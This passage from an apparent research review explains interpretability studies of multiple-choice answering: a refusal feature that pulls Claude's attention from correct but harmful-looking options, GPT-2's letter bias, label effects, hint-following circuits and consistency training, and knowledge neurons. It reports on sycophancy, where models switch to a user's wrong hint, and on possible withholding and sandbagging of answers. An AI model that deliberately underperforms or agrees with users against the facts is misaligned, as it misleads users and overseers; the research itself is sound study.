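To test the first, they added up the activation of the correct-answer feature over the tokens of each option. The total for the right option was lower than without the harmful statement, but it was still higher than the total for the wrong option in about 93% of cases, or roughly 120 questions. Since the model answered only 62 questions correctly, the feature was more active on the right option in at least 58 of the model's 67 errors. Most of the errors therefore don't come from a change in which option this feature marks as correct. The remaining 7% of cases are unexplained.

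The second explanation predicts that the heads that select the answer should still attend mostly to the right option, and a later component, such as the last MLP, should reverse the result. Goel and colleagues found instead that these heads gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. The heads then frequently passed on the wrong answer, so the model does not need a late reversal to produce the error.

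### The refusal feature

The remaining explanation was interference with the heads. The correct-answer feature and the query feature for multiple-choice questions still interacted positively, but another query feature counteracted this by lowering the scores of tokens on which harm-detection features were active. The team named this feature "refuse and redirect". It is normally active in conversations where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

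To judge how large this effect was, the researchers computed the interaction for each of 1,000 random pairs of features in one of the heads. The interaction between the refusal feature and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean of these pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature. The 3.4 figure is best read as a measure of size, not a significance test, because the team had chosen the refusal feature for its strong negative interactions.

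The refusal feature therefore reduces attention to the right option only because of the harm features there. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so harm features that were equally active on both options would change nothing, and they have to be more active on the right one. This would make sense in the made-up question about dogs, because the right answer is also the dangerous one.

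The invented head from above can show the effect. Suppose the harm feature has strength 2 on the right option and 0.25 on the wrong one, and leave all other tokens aside:

| | Score, right option | Score, wrong option | Weight on right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Harmful purpose | 3 − 4 = −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The same, refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
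| The same, harm feature on the wrong option raised to 2 | −1 | −4 | 0.95 |

The correct-answer feature contributes 3 to the right option in every row. The right option loses in the second row because the other pair of features subtracts more.

Goel and colleagues used steering to get causal evidence. When they suppressed the refusal feature in Claude, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, and the heads' attention moved back towards the right option. They got the same accuracy when they suppressed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This narrower test is more informative because it acts through where those heads attend, while suppressing the feature everywhere could change how the model treats the whole request.

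Steering restored accuracy to 93%, and the correct-answer feature favoured the right option in 93% of cases. If the same nine or so questions are the exceptions in both results, the heads would simply be following the feature once the interference is gone. Comparing the results question by question would show whether the exceptions are the same.

### An asymmetry in harm detection

Changing the harm features worked in only one direction, though it should have worked as well as changing the refusal feature if the account were complete. When the researchers strengthened a harm-detection feature on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81%, as the last row of the table would suggest. Weakening it on the right option did not consistently return the model to the right answer, even though in the invented head, lowering the harm feature on that option from 2 to 0.25 would restore the weight to 0.95.

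Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection is spread over many features and layers. Suppose ten features share the example's total strength of 2. Reducing one of them to zero raises the right option's score only from −1 to −0.6, which is still below the wrong option's −0.5. Strengthening a single feature on the wrong option is easier because the effect doesn't depend on how active that feature was before. This explanation also fits the fact that the harm-side intervention needed changes in more layers than the one on the refusal feature.

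The features may also miss part of the mechanism. The refusal feature interacts with the error terms in ways the team could not describe. Some of the signal that lowers the right option's score could therefore come from unlabeled activity that steering the refusal feature does not remove.

A feature's label can also be misleading. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two features that both seemed to stand for green and were both active when a model named the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered instead for the numerical codes that represent colours in software. Similarly, a feature that is active on harmful phrases does not necessarily cause the refusal. This concern is weaker for the refusal feature in the harm-pressure experiment, because steering confirmed its effect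 on the answers.

### Does the model withhold the right answer?

Goel and colleagues describe the behaviour as withholding, and the experiment supports part of that description. For most questions, an internal feature still favours the right option while the output is wrong, and removing one influence on attention restores the right answer. This is stronger evidence than the probe result in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, because the steering changed the model's answers.

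The heads attend less to content that looks harmful, and when there are only two options, attending less to the right one leads the model to choose the wrong one. This mechanism has no step in which the model selects the right option and then decides to give another. A test with four options would help show whether the model withholds the answer strategically. If the refusal feature only pushes attention away from the harmful option, the model should choose whichever of the other three the heads happen to attend to most. A model that redirects the user on purpose might prefer a particular safe or plausible alternative.

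Later work on one of these heads makes the less strategic reading more plausible. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate the head most. The head seems to fetch content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for example in sentiment classification or in a dialogue between two speakers. The team's best guess is that the head does the same thing in all these cases, but they examined only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

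If the head has this broader role, the refusal feature may reduce the model's use of harmful content generally, and the wrong letters would be a side effect of the format. Goel and colleagues found some signs of this broader role. On the same heads, the refusal feature also interacts negatively with a feature for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model typically tells to see a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. In these conversations the model can decline or suggest an alternative, but it can't do either when it must answer with a single letter.

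Reduced attention may also explain other cases in which a model fails to use information it has detected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines models that carry out a routine task without correcting a false claim in the prompt. Their internal signs of surprise at the claim were not reduced, but attention to it in early layers was only about 0.6 times as high as when they did correct it. In late layers, attention to the claim was 2 to 2.3 times as high, but by then the models were already set on completing the task. Models that researchers have deliberately made to underperform also appear to keep their abilities. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found that an intention to underperform forms in early layers and the answer forms only later.

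The base model, which was not trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even after a harmful statement, so the later training must have introduced the effect. That training may have created the refusal feature and its link to harm detection, or extended a mechanism that the base model already used for something else. A natural next step would be to look for the same interaction inside the base model.

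### How general is the effect?

Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. The note covers one model and 129 questions, and its features come from an auxiliary model that reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

Behavioural tests of other models suggest that the effect may not be common. The forum post *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes rewriting multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects so that the user seemed to be a terrorist or criminal. With refusals excluded, accuracy did not fall, except in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct, which more often put their answers in the wrong format. When those two models used the right format, they were as accurate as before. In a separate test on medical questions, users who implied bad intentions got less detailed advice, but each piece of advice was as likely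 to be right.

The setups differ enough that this doesn't contradict the result for Claude. The researchers sampled repeatedly until a model complied, which may have removed the cases where refusal would interfere with the answer. They also wove the bad intentions into the question instead of stating them first. But the finding makes it risky to assume that stating a harmful purpose lowers multiple-choice accuracy in all language models.

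Outside researchers now have better tools for checking. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, offers a public tool from the group OpenMOSS that traces interactions between query and key features. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) extended the HeadVis viewer to more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. To repeat the experiment, researchers would first have to find an open model that answers such questions correctly but gets them wrong when the user states a harmful purpose.

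## GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama: how letter preferences and hints change the answer

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal feature drew attention away from the right option. A model may also choose a wrong letter for a more ordinary reason, such as favouring one letter whatever the question is or following a misleading hint in the prompt. GPT-2 favours one letter to an extreme degree. Misleading hints affect much stronger models, including on questions they answer correctly without a hint.

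### GPT-2's preference for "A"

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) studied four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions with two to five options and kept only questions for which A was wrong. GPT-2 Large still answered A on at least 97.6% of the questions in every set, and GPT-2 Small did so on 32% to 63%. The content of the prompt seems to matter little, since the four models answered A between 65% and 100% of the time when Li and Gao filled the questions and options with random words.

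A preference for a fixed letter requires no information from the options, so an MLP can produce it at the final position without attention. Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at that position and subtracted the correct letter's logit from A's. The difference was largest in a few late layers, such as layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. The last one or two layers of each model favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to overcome the preference for A.

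Next, they looked for individual neurons in those layers. They took the ten neurons that wrote the most to the residual stream and kept those that favoured A over the correct letter by more than 4 logits. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 1853 of layer 9 met this condition every time. Its output vector points most strongly towards the tokens "The", "This", "A", "There", "It" and "In".

Li and Gao interpret this as a stored bias towards A. But these words all often begin English sentences, including "A", which is also an article. After "Answer:", GPT-2 may just be predicting the start of a sentence. On a question about the order of books on a shelf, its four most likely next tokens were "A", "The", "On" and "I", while the correct letter ranked around twentieth. This explanation doesn't fit every neuron they found. One in GPT-2 XL promotes fragments such as "aa" and "aic", which have more to do with the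 letter than with the article.

The preference could also be for the first option, which is always labelled A in these prompts. Labelling the options Q, Z, R and X would help with both problems. A model that expects a sentence should still output "A", even though no option has that label.

### An edit that supplies the right letter

To remove the preference, Li and Gao changed the output vector $v$ of a single neuron:

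$$v_{\text{new}} = v - w_A + 8\,w_c$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_c$ are the output matrix's vectors for A and the correct letter. They tested the edit on questions the model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy before the edit was zero. After they edited neuron 1853, GPT-2 Small answered every question in all five sets correctly. Editing the other models' main neurons raised accuracy to between 27% and 100%.

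These numbers say little about whether the neuron caused the preference, because the edit adds the correct letter itself. Suppose the vectors for all letters have length 1 and any two of them have the dot product $s$. For each unit of the neuron's activation, the edit then widens the gap between the correct letter and A by

$$8(1-s) + (1-s) = 9(1-s)$$

Adding the correct letter accounts for eight ninths of this, and subtracting A for only one ninth. Li and Gao also tried smaller weights in place of 8, while still subtracting A in full. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, GPT-2 Small's accuracy changed as follows:

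| Edited neuron in layer 9 | How often it favoured A by more than 4 logits | Weight 8 | Weight 4 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 100% | 100% | 64.9% | 1.0% |
| 2859 | 61.8% | 60.1% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 788 | 50.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 26.9% |

At the lowest weight, editing neuron 1853 has almost no effect. Neuron 788 is the least implicated of the three, but editing it works best, perhaps because it is more active at the final position and so adds more of the correct letter. An edit like this could probably work on any sufficiently active neuron.

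Li and Gao report similar accuracy on a held-out tenth of the questions, where they say the edit had no access to the correct answers. This result is hard to explain because a neuron's output vector is the same for every question. A single edit could therefore raise the scores of B, C, D and E, but GPT-2 Small would still have to select the correct one itself. A model that ranks the correct letter twentieth is unlikely to do that without a single error.

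The logit lens results are therefore better evidence than the edit. They show that late MLPs directly raise the logit for "A". Deleting the suspected neurons, without adding anything, would test how much the preference for "A" depends on them.

Li and Gao also swapped certain heads' attention to A with their attention to the correct letter. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, this corrected 92% of the answers on two-option questions but only 2% on CommonsenseQA. For most other heads it corrected almost none, which is consistent with the preference for A coming mainly from the MLPs.

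### Labels that lower accuracy

A model can have trouble with letters without favouring any one of them. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, kept the options in the same order and changed only the set of labels. These are the accuracies on RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension benchmark:

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9% | 26.0% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
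| Llama 2 70B | 83.8% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

Mistral 7B loses 26 points on the same passages and questions when the options are labelled with Roman numerals. Llama 2 70B loses much less than Llama 2 7B, so scale helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". They add that models could also mistake "A" for an article, but have seen enough questions labelled A to D to overcome this. GPT-2 had probably not seen enough of these questions.

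To find the heads involved, they patched each attention head of Llama 2 7B with its output on a prompt that differed only in its option labels. A few heads in layers 15 to 25 had a clear effect on the correct answer's logit. The two strongest, in layers 18 and 24, attend almost entirely to the option labels. At the final position, the layer 18 head attends most to the label the model is about to output, much like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

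Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to these heads. But changing the labels from A–D to 1–4 also changes the correct output, so any head that correctly copies a label has to change with it. The test would therefore find such heads even in a model that handled every set of labels equally well.

Ablation gives somewhat better evidence. Setting the outputs of the top 32 heads to zero raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 32.5% when the options were labeled with Roman numerals, but lowered it from 36.5% to 34.5% when they were labeled A to D. So the heads seem to reduce accuracy with Roman numerals and improve it slightly with A to D.

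A gentler intervention did better. Yang and colleagues averaged each head's output over many questions and label sets, and treated the average as the bias. They then amplified whatever differed from it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha e\,(h - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average output, $e$ is larger for heads with stronger effects, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. This raised accuracy on MMLU to 35.9% with Roman numerals and 38.1% with A to D. They tested the method only on Llama 2 7B, which struggles with multiple-choice questions under any labels.

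### Hints that point to a wrong option

Suppose a model answers the corn question correctly with B, and then the user adds "I think the answer is C." The user gives no evidence, but many models switch to C. This is a simple form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Researchers usually study sycophancy separately from other biases.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether different kinds of hint act through the same attention heads. They used four main types, shown here as they might look for the corn question, with blue as option C:

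| Type of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user writes "I think the answer is C." |
| Prior commitment | The prompt contains a fake earlier turn in which the model answered C. |
| Distractor fact | The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about the colour blue. |
| Wrong solved example | The same question appears earlier in the prompt with C marked as correct. |

The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks. The models came from six families, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, but the researchers searched for heads in only some of them. They ran each question with and without the hint, and called it a flip if the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the hinted wrong option with it. Depending on the model and the type of hint, models with assistant training flipped on 4% to 98% of the questions they had answered correctly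 without the hint.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched each head in a band of middle layers at the final position, using its output from the run without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed. Then they patched the best heads together, mostly on flips they had not used for the ranking:

| Model | Heads patched | Flips reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 92% |
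| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B (suggested answers only) | 7 | 80% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed far less, at most 8%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect is spread over more heads, and even sixteen reversed only 58%.

To rule out that the eight heads were just two for each type of hint, the team chose heads using three types and tested them on the fourth. These heads reversed between 81% and 98% of the flips that the fourth type had caused in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 60% and 75% in Gemma 2 9B. Random heads reversed 1% to 6% on average. At least in these two models, the four types of hint share most of the heads that matter.

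### Do reader heads feed writer heads?

Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers and writers. A head is a reader if its strongest attention from the final position usually falls on the hinted letter. It is a writer if patching it reverses many flips and it usually attends most to something else. In the proposed circuit, readers pick up the hinted letter and writers pass its influence on to the output.

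The team tested this path only in Gemma 2 2B, on 76 flips caused by suggested answers. They reset three early readers to their outputs without the hint. In a second run, they also froze three writers at their values from the run with the hint, so that the readers could not act through them. They repeated both runs with three random heads from the same layers.

| Heads reset | Flips reversed | Flips reversed with the writers frozen |
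|---|---|---|
| Three early readers | 17 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Three random heads | 10 of 76 | 3 of 76 |

The difference between 17 and 10 is weak evidence that the readers are special. If the two numbers came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. But both come from the same 76 flips, so the proper comparison depends on how many reversed flips the two groups share. More importantly, the researchers drew only one random set, and another could have reversed 3 flips or 20.

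The second column shows that freezing the writers removed nearly all of the readers' effect and most of the random heads' effect. The writers therefore seem to collect signals from many heads in these layers, as Gupta and colleagues also conclude.

Patching any one of the listed readers in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B reversed almost no flips, which makes the readers look even less important. Part of the gap between readers and writers comes from the definitions, because a head counts as a writer only if patching it has a large effect, while a reader only has to attend to the right place.

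Even that attention is ambiguous. The hinted letter also appears in front of its option, where a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option. Without a hint, the readers in two models attended most to a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of the cases in which the model went on to output it. They did so in only 4% of the cases in which the model answered correctly, and a correct-letter head would show the same pattern.

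### One circuit for many biases, or the usual route to a letter?

The patching experiment has a similar problem. The replacement outputs come from a run without the hint, in which the model answered correctly. Suppose a head has nothing to do with hints and only carries the identity of the chosen option to the end of the prompt. It carries "third option" with the hint and "second option" without it. Copying its output from the run without the hint would bring back B, whatever caused the switch to C. The four types of hint would then share this head because every multiple-choice answer depends on it.

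Some of the writers are probably heads of this kind. The strongest writer in Llama 3.1 8B is L17 H24. Sun and colleagues found that the head in the same position in the previous version, Llama 3 8B, passes on an option's identity with or without persuasion. In OLMo 2 7B, deleting the strongest head reduced flips from 58% to 48%, but also reduced accuracy on questions without hints from 100% to 83%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with those that select answer letters.

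The heads also have some influence when the output is ordinary text, but far less than when it is a letter. When the model had to answer with the text of an option and the hint gave a wrong text, patching the heads reversed 20% of flips in Gemma 2 2B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, while patching random heads reversed under 4%. On open trivia questions with no options, patching the heads reversed 16% of flips in Gemma and 7% in Llama, where the best random set reached 5%.

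The evidence fits a circuit in which a user's opinion and a mislabelled example may act through different early components, but both change which option the late heads pass to the output. There is good evidence that the biases share these late heads, at least where a few heads account for most flips. Whether they also share early components is much less clear, because the experiment measured only what happens at the final position.

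Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by patching the same heads between two questions that have different answers and no hints. If this switches the model to the other question's answer as readily as patching switches it away from a hinted answer, the heads carry answers whether or not the question includes a hint.

Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) proposes a different kind of sharing, in which sycophancy and lying use the same heads. According to Gupta and colleagues, these heads detect errors. A model could use them to register that a user's claim is false and still agree with it. Detecting an error is a different function from passing on an option, so the two studies may have found different mechanisms even though both found shared heads.

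### The heads before post-training

Gupta and colleagues find that the heads involved in sycophancy exist before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Many researchers blame sycophancy on these stages because human raters may reward agreement. The most direct evidence comes from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, which made the base model follow hints in chat format. Patching six heads that they had identified in the assistant version then reversed 53% of the flips, compared with an average of 2% for random heads. Patching only the three writers reversed 48%, and patching only the three readers reversed 2%.

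A weight-copying test supports the same conclusion. The team took Tulu 3 8B, an assistant model built on this base model, after its first stage of post-training, and replaced the query and output weights in the same six heads with the base model's. If post-training had taught these heads to follow hints, the model should then have followed hints less often. It followed them 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. The heads still received their input from the rest of the assistant model, so the test shows only that the change in hint-following does not lie in those particular weights.

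Assistants often appear more sycophantic than base models partly because of the test's format. Most of the base models could hardly answer questions in chat format, so they gave few correct answers that a hint could overturn. In plain text, the Llama 3.1 8B base model flipped on 75% of the questions that both versions answered correctly, and the assistant version flipped on 58%. The flip rate fell significantly after post-training in four of the six pairs. It rose only in OLMo 2 7B, from 33% to 43%, and that rise was no longer significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the letters' logits.

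Very little training is enough to make a model follow hints in chat format. After training on 200 general assistant examples without any hints, the Llama base model followed hints at least as often as Tulu 3 did after 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from the assistant version reversed 54% to 73% of the flips. So a model can start following hints in chat just because it has learned to answer questions in that format.

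Later training can still strengthen the effect. The team compared Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints raised the probability of the hinted option more after this stage than before it. For Tulu 3 8B, the increase was 7.5 percentage points on one set of questions. Giving each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved its response to hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. These layers come just before the late reader heads, which suggests that training mainly changed what reaches those heads.

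The results above are for models that answer immediately. Reasoning before answering reduced how often Tulu 3 8B followed wrong hints from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, probably because a model can recalculate a sum but can't derive a fact it doesn't reliably recall.

### Training a model to ignore hints

Hints are sometimes right, so a good remedy would reduce the errors caused by wrong hints while keeping the accuracy gained from correct ones. Simply reducing attention to the hint does not do this. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints added.

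Consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint, has the same weakness. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each version trains the model to keep one thing the same across the two prompts: its output text, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted letter. All four made the models less likely to follow a suggested answer, the type of hint used in training.

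To test whether the models had become selective about which hints they followed, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint and gave it a hint to either the correct option or another wrong one. The models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time before training and far less often afterward. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points, so the models had not learned to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

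The training objective rewards this, because ignoring every hint makes the two answers match. The training data also gave little reason to trust hints, since 80% of them were wrong. But changing the targets of the output-text version to take the correct answer into account did not help much. In Gemma, correct hints still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the protection against wrong hints became weaker. A different objective may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that gave models hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

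The protection also depended on the hint's position. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, the versions that match activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the errors.

After training, patching the heads from *Many Biases, One Circuit* still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. This suggests that training did not remove the mechanism. However, most of these errors came from types of hint that the training had not covered, so they are weaker evidence about the type it did cover. And if the heads carry chosen options in general, the same result would be expected after any training that leaves the model able to answer questions.

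A second experiment shows more clearly what did change. The researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. For the versions that match activations or attention patterns, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement. Copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. The training therefore seems to weaken the hint's influence before it reaches the heads that pass on the answer.

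One apparent success was partly due to a letter preference. After training to match how often it gives the hinted letter, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions when given no hint. A model that often answers D will appear to resist hints that name A, B or C. The researchers recounted, treating any wrong answer as following the hint and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model preferred. By this count, the method reduced errors by only 18% for hints placed just after the options, half the reduction achieved by training on the output text.

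## Llama 2: neurons tied to a subject or a language

The components described so far mostly turn a model's choice into a letter, and don't explain how the model picks the right option. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked for the knowledge behind that choice in Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They searched its MLPs for neurons that matter for one school subject, such as biology, or one language, such as Russian. They found neurons that influence the answers to particular questions, but their evidence is much weaker for their conclusion that the model has visible regions for different kinds of knowledge, especially school subjects.

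### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The method goes back to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), in which Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that a language model expresses each fact through a handful of MLP neurons. They studied BERT, a small Google model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

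For each fact, Dai and colleagues scored every neuron by how much it contributed to the probability of the right word, and kept the neurons with high scores. They repeated this with other wordings of the same fact, about nine on average, and kept only the neurons that scored high for most wordings. This step should exclude neurons that respond only to a particular phrase. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons.

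This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, the researchers set to zero neurons chosen only for being highly active. This lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a neuron can be very active without contributing much to the answer.

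### Integrated gradients for one neuron

Dai and colleagues scored each neuron's contribution using integrated gradients. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is set to $w$ and nothing else is changed directly, and let $\bar w$ be the neuron's actual activation. A simpler estimate would be $\bar w\,P'(\bar w)$, the activation times the slope of $P$ at that point. This assumes that $P$ is linear between $w = 0$ and $w = \bar w$, but probabilities flatten out as they approach 1.

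Integrated gradients follow the curve instead. The researcher starts with the activation at 0, raises it gradually to $\bar w$, and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$P(\bar w) - P(0) = \int_0^{\bar w} P'(w)\,dw = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\,d\alpha$$

The second step substitutes $w = \alpha \bar w$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the actual activation. The expression on the right is the neuron's attribution score. Chen and colleagues approximated it with 16 steps:

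$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\bar w}{16} \sum_{k=1}^{16} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{16}\,\bar w\right)$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 and the right answer's probability follows the S-shaped curve $P(w) = \sigma(3w - 3)$. The probability is 0.05 when the activation is set to 0 and almost 1 when it is 3, so the neuron contributes 0.95. The quick estimate gives only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat at $w = 3$. The 16-step sum gives 0.94.

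If only one neuron changes, its exact score is the effect of setting it to zero, which one extra run could measure. Gradients save time because one backward pass through the model computes them for all neurons at once. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or 352,256 in total. With 16 steps and three prompts, treating each neuron separately would take about 17 million runs per question. Chen and colleagues needed about two minutes per question, so they must have raised many neurons together. Each score then also depends on the other neurons raised with it, and only approximates the effect of that neuron alone.

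### Four options in place of a long answer

BERT's blanks hold a single token, but many answers are longer. Chen and colleagues therefore turned each question into a multiple-choice question with four options and told the model to output only the letter. They used the probability of the correct letter in place of the probability of the whole answer. They call the method Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution, or QRNCA.

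They asked each question with three differently worded prompts, shuffled the options, and added up each neuron's scores. A neuron that always promotes B should score well only when B is right. But with three prompts, the right option can appear under at most three of the four letters, so shuffling only partly removes such neurons.

Llama 2's neurons also work differently from BERT's. The activation of a neuron in its gated MLPs is a product:

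$$a_i = f_i \cdot \operatorname{SiLU}(g_i)$$

Both $f_i$ and $g_i$ are weighted sums of the entries in the residual stream. The SiLU function acts as a gate, since it is close to zero when $g_i$ is strongly negative. Chen and colleagues computed the attribution for $f_i$, which gave better results than computing it for the gate. Doubling $f_i$ doubles what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and setting $f_i$ to zero makes that contribution zero.

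The next step is to filter out neurons that matter for nearly every question. For each question, the team formed a cluster of neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then multiplied each neuron's attribution score by a weight that falls the more clusters the neuron appears in:

$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{\text{number of clusters}}{\text{clusters containing the neuron} + 1}$$

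With 600 clusters, a neuron in 5 of them gets a weight of $\ln(600/6) = 4.6$, and a neuron in 299 gets $\ln(600/300) = 0.7$. This can reverse the order of two neurons:

| | Attribution score | Clusters | Weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare neuron | 0.01 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| Recurring neuron | 0.05 | 299 | 0.7 | 0.035 |

Finally, the team took the 20 neurons with the highest final scores for each question and removed what they call common neurons, which appear in more than 30% of all clusters. With 600 clusters, the cut-off is 180, so the recurring neuron in the table would be removed anyway. On average, 11 to 17 neurons per question remained, depending on the subject or language. The method keeps only neurons that raise the right letter's probability, so it misses those that lower a model's accuracy.

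The common neurons are mostly in the top layer. When Chen and colleagues projected their output vectors onto the vocabulary, they found punctuation, months, words such as "and", and the letters B and C. So at least some neurons in Llama 2 favour a particular letter, which the averages for whole MLPs in Olmo could not show. A few of the top-layer neurons left after filtering still represented option letters.

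### Doubling the neurons or setting them to zero

The team tested QRNCA on 552 high school questions from MMLU in six subjects (biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography). They also used 600 questions in six languages (Arabic, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese) about facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. One question is where Sergey Lavrov was born, with the options Montevideo, Bengaluru, Parsons and Moscow.

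They doubled each question's neurons or set them to zero, and measured the percentage change in the right letter's probability. Then they made the same change while the model answered unrelated questions. Dividing the average related change by the average unrelated change, without regard to sign, gives a ratio that should be high if the neurons are specific. For zeroing, the results were:

| Neurons set to zero | Subjects: related | Subjects: unrelated | Ratio | Languages: related | Languages: unrelated | Ratio |
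|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.06% | +0.11% | 0.55 | −0.01% | −0.01% | 1.0 |
| Most active | −45.4% | −45.1% | 1.0 | −31.0% | −28.9% | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to four options | −85.7% | −85.3% | 1.0 | −86.7% | −48.2% | 1.8 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | −59.3% | −33.6% | 1.8 | −71.5% | −8.4% | 8.5 |
| QRNCA | −27.7% | −5.0% | 5.6 | −56.2% | +1.6% | 36.0 |

For doubling, Chen and colleagues report a ratio of 4.4 for subjects and 41.2 for languages. The language ratio doesn't match their own averages of 248.64% for related questions and 6.91% for unrelated ones, which give a ratio of 36.0.

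In the table, the adapted knowledge neurons have by far the largest effect on subject questions, but they affect unrelated questions just as much, so they probably help the model answer any multiple-choice question. Filtering removes most of the effect on unrelated questions, but also about two thirds of the effect on subject questions.

Ratios like 36 are less impressive than they look, because the ratio grows very large when the unrelated change is close to zero. If the unrelated change for languages had been 3.2% instead of 1.6%, the ratio would have halved, even though the neurons would have affected their own questions just as much. Even random neurons had a ratio of 2.0 when the team doubled them for language questions, and the changes were only 0.08% and 0.04%.

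Percentage changes can also exaggerate the effect of doubling. A rise from 1% to 3.5% is a 250% increase, but the model would still choose another letter.

Doubling the neurons changed 12.6% of the subject answers, and setting them to zero changed 18.2%. For languages, the figures were 16.6% and 24.8%. Doing the same to random neurons changed at most 0.3% of answers, so the effect is real but moderate. Setting the adapted knowledge neurons to zero changed only 3.8% of subject answers, even though it lowered the right letter's probability by 86%. The probabilities of all four letters probably fell together, so their order seldom changed.

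In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in BERT. They used the knowledge-neuron method to trace grammatical number to two neurons, one for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". When they suppressed the plural neuron, the probabilities of many plural words dropped. But editing the relevant neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices across several kinds of agreement between such words and nouns. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns in how words occur together, and that calling this knowledge is an oversimplification. Their result also shows that the method can find neurons tied to grammar as readily as neurons tied to facts.

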